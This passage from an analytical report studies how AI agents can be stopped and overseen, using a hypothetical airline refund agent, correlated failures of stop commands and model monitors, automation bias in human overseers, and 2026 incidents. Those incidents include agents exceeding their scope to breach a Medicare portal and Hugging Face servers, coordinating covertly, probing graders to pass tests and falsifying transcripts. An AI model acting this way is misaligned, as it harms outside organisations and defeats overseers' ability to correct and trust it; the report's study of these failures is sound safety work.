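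The airline can avoid much of this conflict by letting all 20 employees stop the agent but only two restart it or raise the refund limit. A thief with an ordinary account can then cause an outage, which would be serious during a storm, but can't pay himself.

Supervisors also need to see what the agent is doing, but anyone who steals a supervisor's account can see the same information. If the console displays every conversation, a stolen account exposes the conversations of 2,000 passengers a day. The airline could show supervisors only the booking number, the amount and the agent's reason until they open a case, and record each time they open one. This protects data but weakens control somewhat, because a supervisor may not notice a disclosure in a conversation she has not opened.

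Robustness can also interfere with control. Engineers often install a program that restarts a service when it crashes. If this program can't tell a crash from a deliberate shutdown, it will restart an agent that a supervisor has just stopped. Similarly, if the supervisor revokes the agent's access to the payment service, an agent built to cope with broken tools may treat the refusal as a fault and try the backup payment service. A robustness tester would record this as a successful recovery, even though the agent got around the supervisor's order.

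The hardest conflict is over which instructions the agent should follow. Attackers can type orders to the agent directly or hide them in documents it reads, which CEN-CENELEC calls direct and indirect prompt injection. Developers want the agent to keep to its original instructions despite these attacks. But a supervisor who corrects the agent in the same chat is also trying to change its instructions, so the agent has to distinguish genuine corrections from attacks.

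Suppose 1,000 messages a month tell the agent to change its rules, and only 10 come from supervisors. The invented numbers below illustrate the trade-off.

| Setting | False orders rejected | Real orders rejected | False orders obeyed | Real orders ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99% | 10% | About 10 | 1 |
| Strict | 99.9% | 40% | About 1 | 4 |

The strict setting would look better in a security report and worse in a controllability report. If the agent asks for confirmation of doubtful orders instead of rejecting them, it ignores fewer but takes longer to obey, and it may send more refunds while it waits.

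A separate channel with its own login solves the problem for commands that ordinary software can carry out, such as "stop" and "pause". The agent can then ignore every order in the chat. Some corrections still have to reach the model as text, for example "don't promise hotel vouchers to passengers on tonight's Lisbon flight". For these, the developer has to test both how often the agent obeys strangers and how often it ignores its supervisors, because a single score for resisting changed instructions would go up when the agent ignored either group.

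### When one fault causes the harm and disables the stop

Control also depends on robustness and security. ISO/IEC lists interrupted communication, limited resources and security among the causes of the out-of-control state. A broken network link or an overloaded server is a robustness problem, and a thief who locks out the supervisors is a security problem, but the airline loses control in both cases. ISO/IEC also notes that controllability can in turn improve reliability and functional safety.

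This has a large effect on the arithmetic of risk. Suppose each action that the agent takes has a probability $h$ of 1 in 1,000 of being harmful, and the stop fails with probability $q$, 1 time in 100. If the two are independent, the probability of a harmful action that nobody can stop is

$$h \times q = \frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

Now suppose that a share $s$ of the harmful actions, 20%, comes from a fault that also disables the stop. In those cases the stop always fails, and in the others it still fails 1 time in 100:

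$$h\,[\,s+(1-s)\,q\,] = 0.001\times(0.2+0.8\times 0.01) = 0.000208$$

That is about 1 in 4,800, or 21 times the original risk. The next table gives the number of harmful actions per million that nobody could stop, for different shares and for a stop that is 100 times better.

| Share of harmful actions with a shared cause | Stop fails 1 time in 100 | Stop fails 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.1 |
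| 1% | 20 | 10 |
| 5% | 60 | 50 |
| 20% | 208 | 200 |

If 1% of harmful actions have a cause that also makes the stop fail, the risk doubles. If 20% do, making the stop a hundred times more reliable reduces the risk by only 4%, so an engineer would do much better to look for the shared cause.

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common cause failures as failures of multiple components from shared root causes. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method for the Analysis*, add that such a failure also needs a coupling mechanism that lets the cause reach several components. If an expired security certificate cuts off both the fare database and the console, the expiry is the cause and the shared certificate is the coupling. Separate certificates would remove the coupling,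 so one could expire without cutting off both.

Engineers commonly summarise the problem as a beta factor, the fraction of failures that have a common cause. Under IEC 61508, they can estimate it from a checklist about design and operation, but Shorthill and colleagues point out that there is little operating data for estimating such parameters for software. An airline that uses 20% in its calculation is therefore mostly guessing and should check whether its decision would change at 5% or 40%.

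Testing the stop command on a healthy agent does not reveal the shared cause. The airline could run 3,000 stops without a failure and still have the risks in the right-hand part of the table, so it has to test the stop while the agent is misbehaving. If the stop fails in 20.8% of harmful cases, the chance of 13 successes in a row is below 5%, so a small number of such trials can expose a problem of this size. But the testers have to cause the harm in realistic ways. If they only feed the agent wrong fares, they won't find a fault in the network.

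Running two copies of the stop service may not help. Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical copies protect against hardware faults, because hardware usually breaks independently, but a repeatable design fault is present in every copy, so tolerating it requires separate designs. A less reliable stop can prevent more harm if it fails independently of the agent. An employee who telephones the bank to block outgoing payments might fail 1 time in 20, but if her telephone shares no fault with the agent, only 50 harmful actions per million would get through, compared with 208 for the more reliable stop that shares a cause of failure with the agent.

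Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same argument about methods for making AI safe. If ten layers of protection each failed 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten would fail in one in ten billion cases, but if they always failed together, they would be no better than one layer. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method whose failures differ from those of the other methods.

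### AI monitors share faults too

Independence is especially doubtful when one language model monitors another. If a second model reads each refund request and pauses the agent when something looks wrong, a request that misleads the agent may well mislead the second model too.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models and found that pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong. In one set of data, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had publicly stated a direct connection between them. The errors of more accurate models were also more correlated. An airline that buys a better monitor might therefore get fewer mistakes overall, but the monitor could share a larger proportion of its remaining mistakes with the agent it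 checks.

The same problem can affect the software around the model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance, and a majority vote among five of them achieved less than half the improvement expected if their failures had been independent. If one model writes the airline's stop command and a similar model writes the tests for it, both may overlook the same case.

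*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the closest evidence on stopping agents. Yang tested gates that decide whether an agent's proposed action may go ahead, on 560 actions that they should have blocked. One gate used 174 fixed rules to search the action's text for patterns. The others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
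|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Two models together missed far more than the product of their individual miss rates, while the misses of the rules and the model were almost independent. The study also shows that a gate's own score can mislead. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule gate's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

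This is good support for keeping fixed rules such as the airline's refund gate, although the exact figures may not carry over. The work is a single-author preprint. The developers had already added rules in response to some of the test cases, and the rules missed 52.9% of an outside set of cases. Nobody adapted the attacks to the gates. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, and might then choose wording that also fooled the judge. It's also unclear how much of the overlap between judges comes from their similarity and how much from hard cases. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%.

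### An assurance case for stopping a refund

Three good test reports need an explanation of why, together, they show that a system is safe. An assurance case provides this with a claim about what should be true, evidence such as test results and design documents, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that in aviation and medical devices, such cases put the burden of proof on the developer.

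For the airline, the claim could be "the agent can be stopped before a refund is paid". The 3,000 stop commands that worked support this claim but don't prove it. The trials may have used a test copy, and even a perfect stop command is no use if the money leaves before anyone can react.

The claim first needs a more exact form. Once a payment request has gone to the bank, the supervisor can no longer intervene, so the airline needs a delay in which to act. Suppose the gate holds every approved refund for two minutes. The argument then rests on a time budget:

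$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{hold}}$$

Allowing 60 seconds to notice a bad refund, 30 to decide and 5 for the command to work gives a total of 95 seconds, which leaves 25 to spare. The main claim now depends on five smaller ones.

| Smaller claim | Why the case needs it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund waits two minutes at the gate | A second route to the bank would avoid the delay | A review of permissions; attempts to pay by other routes |
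| A supervisor notices and decides within 90 seconds | The command does nothing until somebody gives it | Timed drills with planted bad refunds |
| The stop takes effect within 5 seconds | A late stop lets the money go | Automatic trials in every state and under full load |
| Only authorised people can restart the agent or shorten the delay | An attacker could undo the stop | Attacks on the console and its accounts |
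| Whatever causes a bad refund leaves the stop working | Trials on a healthy agent do not show this | Stop trials during faults and attacks |

Only the claim about five seconds can be checked by testing the control alone. Attempts to use other routes or break into accounts are ordinary security work, and trials during faults and attacks need people from all three fields.

The main claim fails if any of the five smaller ones does, so the assessor can add their failure probabilities to get an upper limit, even if the failures aren't independent. If supervisors miss the deadline in 10% of cases and each of the other four claims fails in 0.1%, the total is at most 10.4%. Thousands more trials of the stop command would hardly change that figure. But when the airline relies on a backup that matters only if the main protection fails, it has to know whether the two failures are independent before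 multiplying their probabilities.

As with a record of use, a change to the system can invalidate part of the case. When the model changes, the airline should repeat the trials during faults and attacks, because the new model can cause bad refunds in new ways. If the bank starts accepting payments through another service, somebody has to check again that every refund passes through the gate.

### Does controllability need its own claim?

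There is a good case that existing assurance already covers controllability. Machines have long had emergency stops, and IEC 61508 lets engineers treat one as a safety function with a required failure rate. NIST places shutdown under safety, and CEN's draft places intervenability under security. Safety and security engineers also know how to run most of the tests in the airline's assurance case. An extra certificate would cost money, and it might do harm if it encouraged testers to try the stop command on its own, which hides shared causes of failure.

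This reply works well where engineers know the hazards beforehand. A safety function deals with a hazard that somebody has identified, such as a hand in a press. But the airline may need to stop its agent for reasons nobody identified in advance, including a court order, a new refund policy or an answer that looks odd. An agent that follows an outdated policy perfectly isn't malfunctioning or under attack, so neither a safety team nor a security team has an obvious reason to test whether someone can redirect it.

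Security standards leave a similar gap. CEN-CENELEC defines availability as being accessible and usable on demand by an authorised entity. A good stop command fits this definition well, but availability only covers commands that exist, so a system without a stop command does not count as a security incident. The AI Act likewise treats human oversight (Article 14) separately from robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

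The stronger position is therefore to require a separate claim but not a separate set of tests. Somebody at the airline should have to state which commands work, for whom and how fast, because a good accuracy score, like those in the Princeton study of agent reliability, doesn't show this. Most of the evidence can come from robustness and security testing, provided the testers also try the stop command during those tests. For an airline whose safety case already includes all five smaller claims, a controllability certificate would add little.

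An experiment could test how much of controllability existing safety and security assessments cover. Engineers could plant 20 faults in copies of the agent's controls, such as a restart program that undoes a shutdown, a second payment route and a pause that fails under load. One team would carry out its usual safety and security assessment without knowing about the faults, and another would work from a controllability claim. If both teams found the same faults, the separate claim would be hard to justify. If the safety and security team missed the faults that involved neither an attacker nor a listed hazard, the purpose of an extra controllability report would be to cover them.

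## Can the people in charge use the control they are given?

The weakest claim in the airline's assurance case was that a supervisor would notice a bad refund and decide to stop it within 90 seconds. She may believe the agent's wrong answer, or work out what is wrong only after the refund has gone out.

How much a person has to notice depends on their job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangements. People are "in the loop" if they approve each decision, "on the loop" if they watch and step in when something looks wrong, and "over the loop" if they set objectives and review overall results. At the airline, an employee who approves each refund is in the loop, a supervisor at the console is on it, and a manager who sets the refund limit and reads the monthly totals is over it.

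### Automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act warns about automation bias, which means relying too much on a system's output. This bias leads to two kinds of error. A supervisor makes an error of commission if she approves a refund because the agent recommends it, even though the booking on her screen shows that the passenger took the flight. She makes an error of omission if she misses a duplicate refund because no alarm went off.

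*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

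| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the product was simulated. The figures also compare results with good and bad suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

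*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, explains a stricter measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. It counts only cases where a person was right at first and then switched to the system's wrong answer. An airline could apply it by having supervisors judge a batch of old refunds twice, before and after seeing the agent's recommendations.

A simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals did include a baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice increased the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. The tenfold increase probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. An airline that measures only the combined accuracy of agent and supervisor could therefore record an improvement even if its supervisors catch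 fewer of the agent's mistakes.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that found little or none. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they had no stake in and knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found little or no bias tested experts on tasks similar to their own work. People may check more carefully when the answer matters to them. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise doesn't reliably prevent automation bias.

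The randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides some reassuring evidence from ordinary care. It compared doctors who had help from a chatbot with doctors who did not. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two groups' clinical notes apart, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot. The trial does not show how many of the chatbot's mistakes they would have caught.

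The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An airline therefore has to measure its own supervisors' error rate rather than take it from a study of radiologists.

### Ben Green's criticism

Lawmakers have mostly written rules on human oversight without waiting for such measurements. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

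His first objection is that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody rubber-stamp them. Discretion often makes decisions worse, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges made the opposite mistake and often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. As for meaningful involvement, explanations can lead people to trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

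Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes flawed systems look safe and shifts the blame to frontline staff. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet the department's leaders had chosen the system, and the chief had said it was wrong 96% of the time.

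Some evidence counts against the general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The studies of experts at their own work also count against that claim. Green accepts that better training and design could bring some improvement, but says it is an open question how much.

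His criticism also covers only human oversight as he defines it, which is human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific decision. Judging whether one refund is correct is much harder than noticing that an agent has issued 300 refunds in an hour. The evidence he collects is therefore a strong argument against relying on supervisors to approve refunds one by one, but a weaker one against giving them a stop command for obvious failures.

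Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it. This is a weak defence of the Act, because the bias persists even when people have explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

Green would keep people in these decisions, but he proposes that an agency should first justify in writing why it needs the algorithm, with evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and then get approval from the public or an elected body. Until an agency has that evidence, everyone should assume the oversight doesn't work. An airline could adopt the same default without a public vote, by not counting its supervisors as a safeguard in the assurance case until it has tested them.

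### What car engineers count as controllable

Car engineers already account formally for drivers' ability to prevent harm. In the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, controllability is the chance that the driver or other people involved can avoid harm by reacting in time. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that "the driver" means an average driver in suitable condition and with standard training. Engineers assign each hazardous event to one of four controllability classes.

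| Class | Description | Customary threshold: people who could avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% |

The percentages are conventional guide values, and anyone who relies on them in a safety case should check them against the current edition of the standard. Showing that 99% of drivers can cope would require testing about 300 drivers with no failures, by the same bound used for failure-free refunds.

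The controllability class affects how carefully engineers have to build the car. They combine it with the severity of the possible harm and with exposure (how often the situation arises) to get a required integrity level. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), better controllability can lower that level, and removing the driver raises both the requirements and the cost. Overestimating drivers therefore allows weaker engineering. The airline would make the same mistake if it left out the refund gate because a supervisor was watching. By the customary thresholds, bad refunds fall in C3 if the supervisor catches 80% of them. Engineers generally use that class when there may be no capable driver at all.

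The classes also assume that the driver is paying attention, as Shinde and colleagues note. In a study of systems that keep a car in the middle of its lane, NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, describes how some switch off when their sensors detect that the driver is not engaged. Control then passes to a driver who is not ready for it, and possibly nobody is steering.

Shinde and colleagues propose rating how reliably a driverless car can reach a safe condition in time by itself. They compare the fallback that engineers designed with the one the car can achieve in a given situation, since a plan to pull over is little use when the hard shoulder is blocked. The airline's plan to hand conversations to staff could similarly fail at three in the morning if no staff are available.

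### How long people take to resume control

Some cars drive themselves but signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It measures takeover time from the signal to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, the average across studies was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In data from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers, the average was only 1.14 seconds, so results from driving simulators may not match those from real cars.

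Average takeover times are a poor basis for design because some drivers need much longer. Drivers also start moving the wheel before they have dealt with the problem. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites research showing that takeover time alone does not establish whether a takeover is safe, because the quality of the takeover also depends on how well the driver understands the situation.

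Liang and colleagues find that outcomes improve when a warning gives drivers more time than they need, but get worse again when it comes much too early. One reason is that drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long each driver will need and adding a margin.

### Twenty-five more actions and 208 alarms

A supervisor usually needs longer than a driver, because she has to read a conversation before she knows what is wrong. Suppose the airline's agent acts every 2 seconds and she needs 50 seconds to notice a problem and decide what to do. Even if the stop then works instantly, the agent has taken

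$$\frac{50}{2} = 25$$

more actions. On a bad day, when she needs three minutes, it takes 90. Training her to react in 40 seconds would prevent only five of the 25.

Spotting the problem is also harder than it sounds. At that pace the agent takes 10,000 actions in about five and a half hours. If 10 of them are harmful, and a reviewer catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the number of alarms is

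$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 9{,}990 = 8 + 199.8 \approx 208$$

Only 8 of the 208 alarms, or one in 26, are real, and two harmful actions raise no alarm. Most alarms are false because harmful actions are rare, as with the monitors on OpenAI's training runs. The people who respond to the alarms soon learn that the next one is almost certainly false.

The same numbers illustrate how human overrides can do more harm than good, as Green warns. If the reviewer blocks everything she flags, she stops 8 harmful actions and about 200 good ones. This is worthwhile only if a harmful action does at least 25 times as much damage as blocking a good one. That may well be true of revealing a passenger's home address to a stranger, but probably not of overpaying a refund by €20. She also has to read all 10,000 actions, which at ten seconds each takes nearly 28 hours, a day's work for about four people.

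### What the remedies cost

Making the agent wait for approval is the surest way to give a supervisor more time. If every refund needs her approval, none goes out before she decides. Approving 100 refunds a day at two minutes each takes 200 minutes of staff time, and passengers wait longer for their money. Approving every chat message in 2,000 conversations would be impractical, but software could protect some data by holding back only messages that contain another passenger's booking number.

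Approvers are still open to automation bias, especially since nearly every request they see is fine. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends that doctors explicitly confirm an AI's recommendation, and document that they did, before it enters a patient's record. A stronger version would have the airline's employee work out the refund before she sees the agent's figure. Green cites experiments in which prompts of this kind improved decisions. But they take most of the time the agent was supposed to save, so the airline would probably reserve them for large refunds.

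Automatic limits work even if nobody notices a problem. If the payment software allows at most five refunds a minute, no more than five can go out in the 50 seconds the supervisor takes to react. During a storm, however, the same limit would delay hundreds of legitimate refunds. Somebody then needs the authority to raise it, and a tired supervisor may do so at the wrong moment.

Better alarms would also help. If the airline could cut wrong flags from 2% to 0.2% without missing more harmful actions, there would be 28 alarms a day instead of 208, and 8 would still be real. In practice, a stricter threshold usually means missing more harmful actions. If the share caught also fell from 80% to 60%, there would be 26 alarms a day, and four harmful actions would get through instead of two. The airline has to decide whether 182 fewer interruptions a day are worth missing two more harmful actions.

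People who rarely intervene also need practice. Automation can make the remaining work harder while the people who do it lose their skills, so an employee may have to take over the hardest conversation of the month after weeks of only watching. If each of the airline's 20 supervisors spent two hours a month answering passengers without the agent and rehearsing a takeover, it would take 40 paid hours a month. This practice would also reveal faults, such as a supervisor's account that lacks permission to stop the agent, but it wouldn't shorten the queue of alarms.

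### Testing oversight: checklists or experiments

To check whether a company's oversight works, an authority can inspect the company's arrangements or observe its overseers at work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches for the AI Act. In the first, an auditor might use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has heard about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. This is simple and fairly cheap, but a company could meet every item on the list even if its overseers catch no errors.

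In an experiment, real overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers measured whether they detected wrong outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode bad decisions correctly. Researchers could also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining the system's reasons. Langer and colleagues warn that these experiments require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the tests after a software update or a change of staff.

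The airline example shows roughly how much work a test takes. Suppose testers plant 60 harmful actions and supervisors catch 48, or 80%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 88%. If harmful actions are as rare in the test as in real work, one in 1,000, the supervisors have to read 60,000 actions to meet 60 harmful ones, which takes 167 hours at ten seconds each. Testers could plant errors more densely, but people who find one every few minutes will probably look harder than usual. Hiding ten a day in the supervisors' ordinary work for six days would take less extra time, with software that keeps the planted actions from taking effect.

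Some requirements are hard to test by either method. No agreed standard defines when an overseer is sufficiently aware of automation bias, and no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Langer and colleagues argue that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best one possible. The uncertainty could also discourage small businesses from using AI.

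Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But oversight can clearly pass a checklist and still not work, so the harm a missed error would do is a better reason to require an experiment. A checklist is probably enough for a tool that sorts applications by date, but a tool that rejects applicants should need evidence that recruiters notice wrongful rejections.

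Green wants the tests done before an agency adopts an algorithm. Laypeople would try it first in a laboratory, where finding problems takes few resources, followed by the practitioners who would use it. He also wants agencies to keep monitoring its use after adoption, because people's habits change. Judges in Kentucky, for example, at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits, according to a 2018 study by Stevenson cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

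*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct evaluation. An assessor who applied this to the airline would ask for the supervisors' miss rate and the stop command's failure rate, both measured on the same busy afternoon.

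## What the incidents of 2026 show about data, systems and their surroundings

An airline can use drills to measure how long its supervisors take to notice and stop a harmful action. In the real incidents of 2026, the developers of the most capable models took from hours to months to do so. The incidents began in the developers' own tests, but the agents entered the systems of organisations that had no part in those tests.

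### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from government emails and text messages released on 23 November. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. There it read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent also saw non-public aggregate statistics. The portal holds no individual health or financial data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed such data elsewhere.

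The breach took place on 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September.

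OpenAI took up to 55 of the 84 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to check the facts. A stop command could have helped only on the first day, while the agent was still working. Services Australia could have closed the portal at any time but had seen no reason to. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the email.

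First, the agent exceeded its authorised scope, since nobody had asked it for non-public files. Then the portal's security failed against an intrusion that Kwon called "not super-sophisticated". Services Australia rated the impact as low, but that was mostly luck. The same agent, with as little monitoring, could have done much more harm on a portal with patient records.

OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than the previous twelve weeks, and it gives a system's owner time to repair it.

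### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had much more warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face. By May, agents in its training runs were leaving one another messages on an internal service, a use nobody had intended. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that an internal team saw some of this around 26 May, along with forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents in a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym took over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

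The service broke down on 4 July. Staff discovered the takeover the next day, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with its public models.

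Hugging Face ended the attack itself. The last recorded action came on 13 July, after its security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, too many for any supervisor to have approved one by one. They averaged one every 22 seconds, although most fell on a single day.

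OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's public disclosure. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. It found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, nine days after the agents first extracted credentials from the production servers.

By then agents had also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. An alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. The same break-in could therefore have caused both the harm and the failure to notice it. Responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, because ending a run does not undo the changes made during it.

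### What METR found

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, describes the attack from the agents' side. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

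If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most about 6% of them used the message board. More than half of those that did went on to attack Hugging Face. These failures were not independent, because any agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others. Testing one agent at a time would have been a poor way to predict what the group would do.

The agents were trying to pass the test without doing the work, but OpenAI and METR differ on the specific motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for the solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

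METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the AI did not know it was hacking. The difference matters for control because clearer instructions might be enough for an agent that misunderstands its limits, but one that knowingly exceeds them needs limits it can't cross.

The accounts of the logs are harder to reconcile. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Both can be true if the agents changed one record and the monitors read another. Auditability, one of the properties Li and colleagues require of a controllable agent, depends on investigators knowing which record is which.

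### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Google

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Google has also disclosed that its models entered real organisations during misconfigured tests.

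The configuration failed first in these cases. An agent that is instructed to break into a practice target but is connected to a real one can do harm while following its instructions. Anthropic could have ended its tests at any time, but up to four months passed between the oldest test and the disclosure. Configuration doesn't explain everything, since Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to METR's summary in The Decoder.

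### AISI's 122 runs

Incident reports seldom include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has that number for its July 2026 tests. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 15%.

The 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs. If they had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 18 runs, so they were clustered. Some tasks may have provoked them, or an agent that oversteps once may be likely to do so again. In either case, a monitor that ended each run at its first unsanctioned action would have prevented the nine later actions but not the first one in each of the ten runs.

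### What tests without safeguards say about released products

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the hacking tests without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviewer that its products have. The agent that entered the Medicare portal also lacked the usual safeguards. Failure rates from these tests therefore can't be applied directly to ChatGPT or to an airline's agent. Some of the agents in the hacking tests were also allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's outside customers get, and the longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to use the message board.

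After the attack, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions of a released product. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

These results are encouraging but preliminary, and OpenAI obtained them after it knew which behaviour to look for. On ControlBench, safety instructions made little difference. A hundredfold reduction may still leave a problem at scale. If it cut a failure rate from 5% to 0.05%, an airline with 2,000 conversations a day would still have one failure a day. This figure is only an illustration, because an airline's agent has fewer chances to attack anything than an agent that OpenAI has told to hack.

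The missing safeguards also do not explain why the agents could reach Hugging Face. A developer that removes the safeguards on a model's behaviour has to rely more on containment, and in July that containment had just failed. Hugging Face and Services Australia were affected even though OpenAI had not released the system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act would not have helped them, because it applies only after release.

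### Was it containment?

The misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Google are the clearest evidence that containment was the problem. The attack on Hugging Face also supports this reading, since agents with no route to the internet could not have harmed anyone outside OpenAI, whatever they were trying to do.

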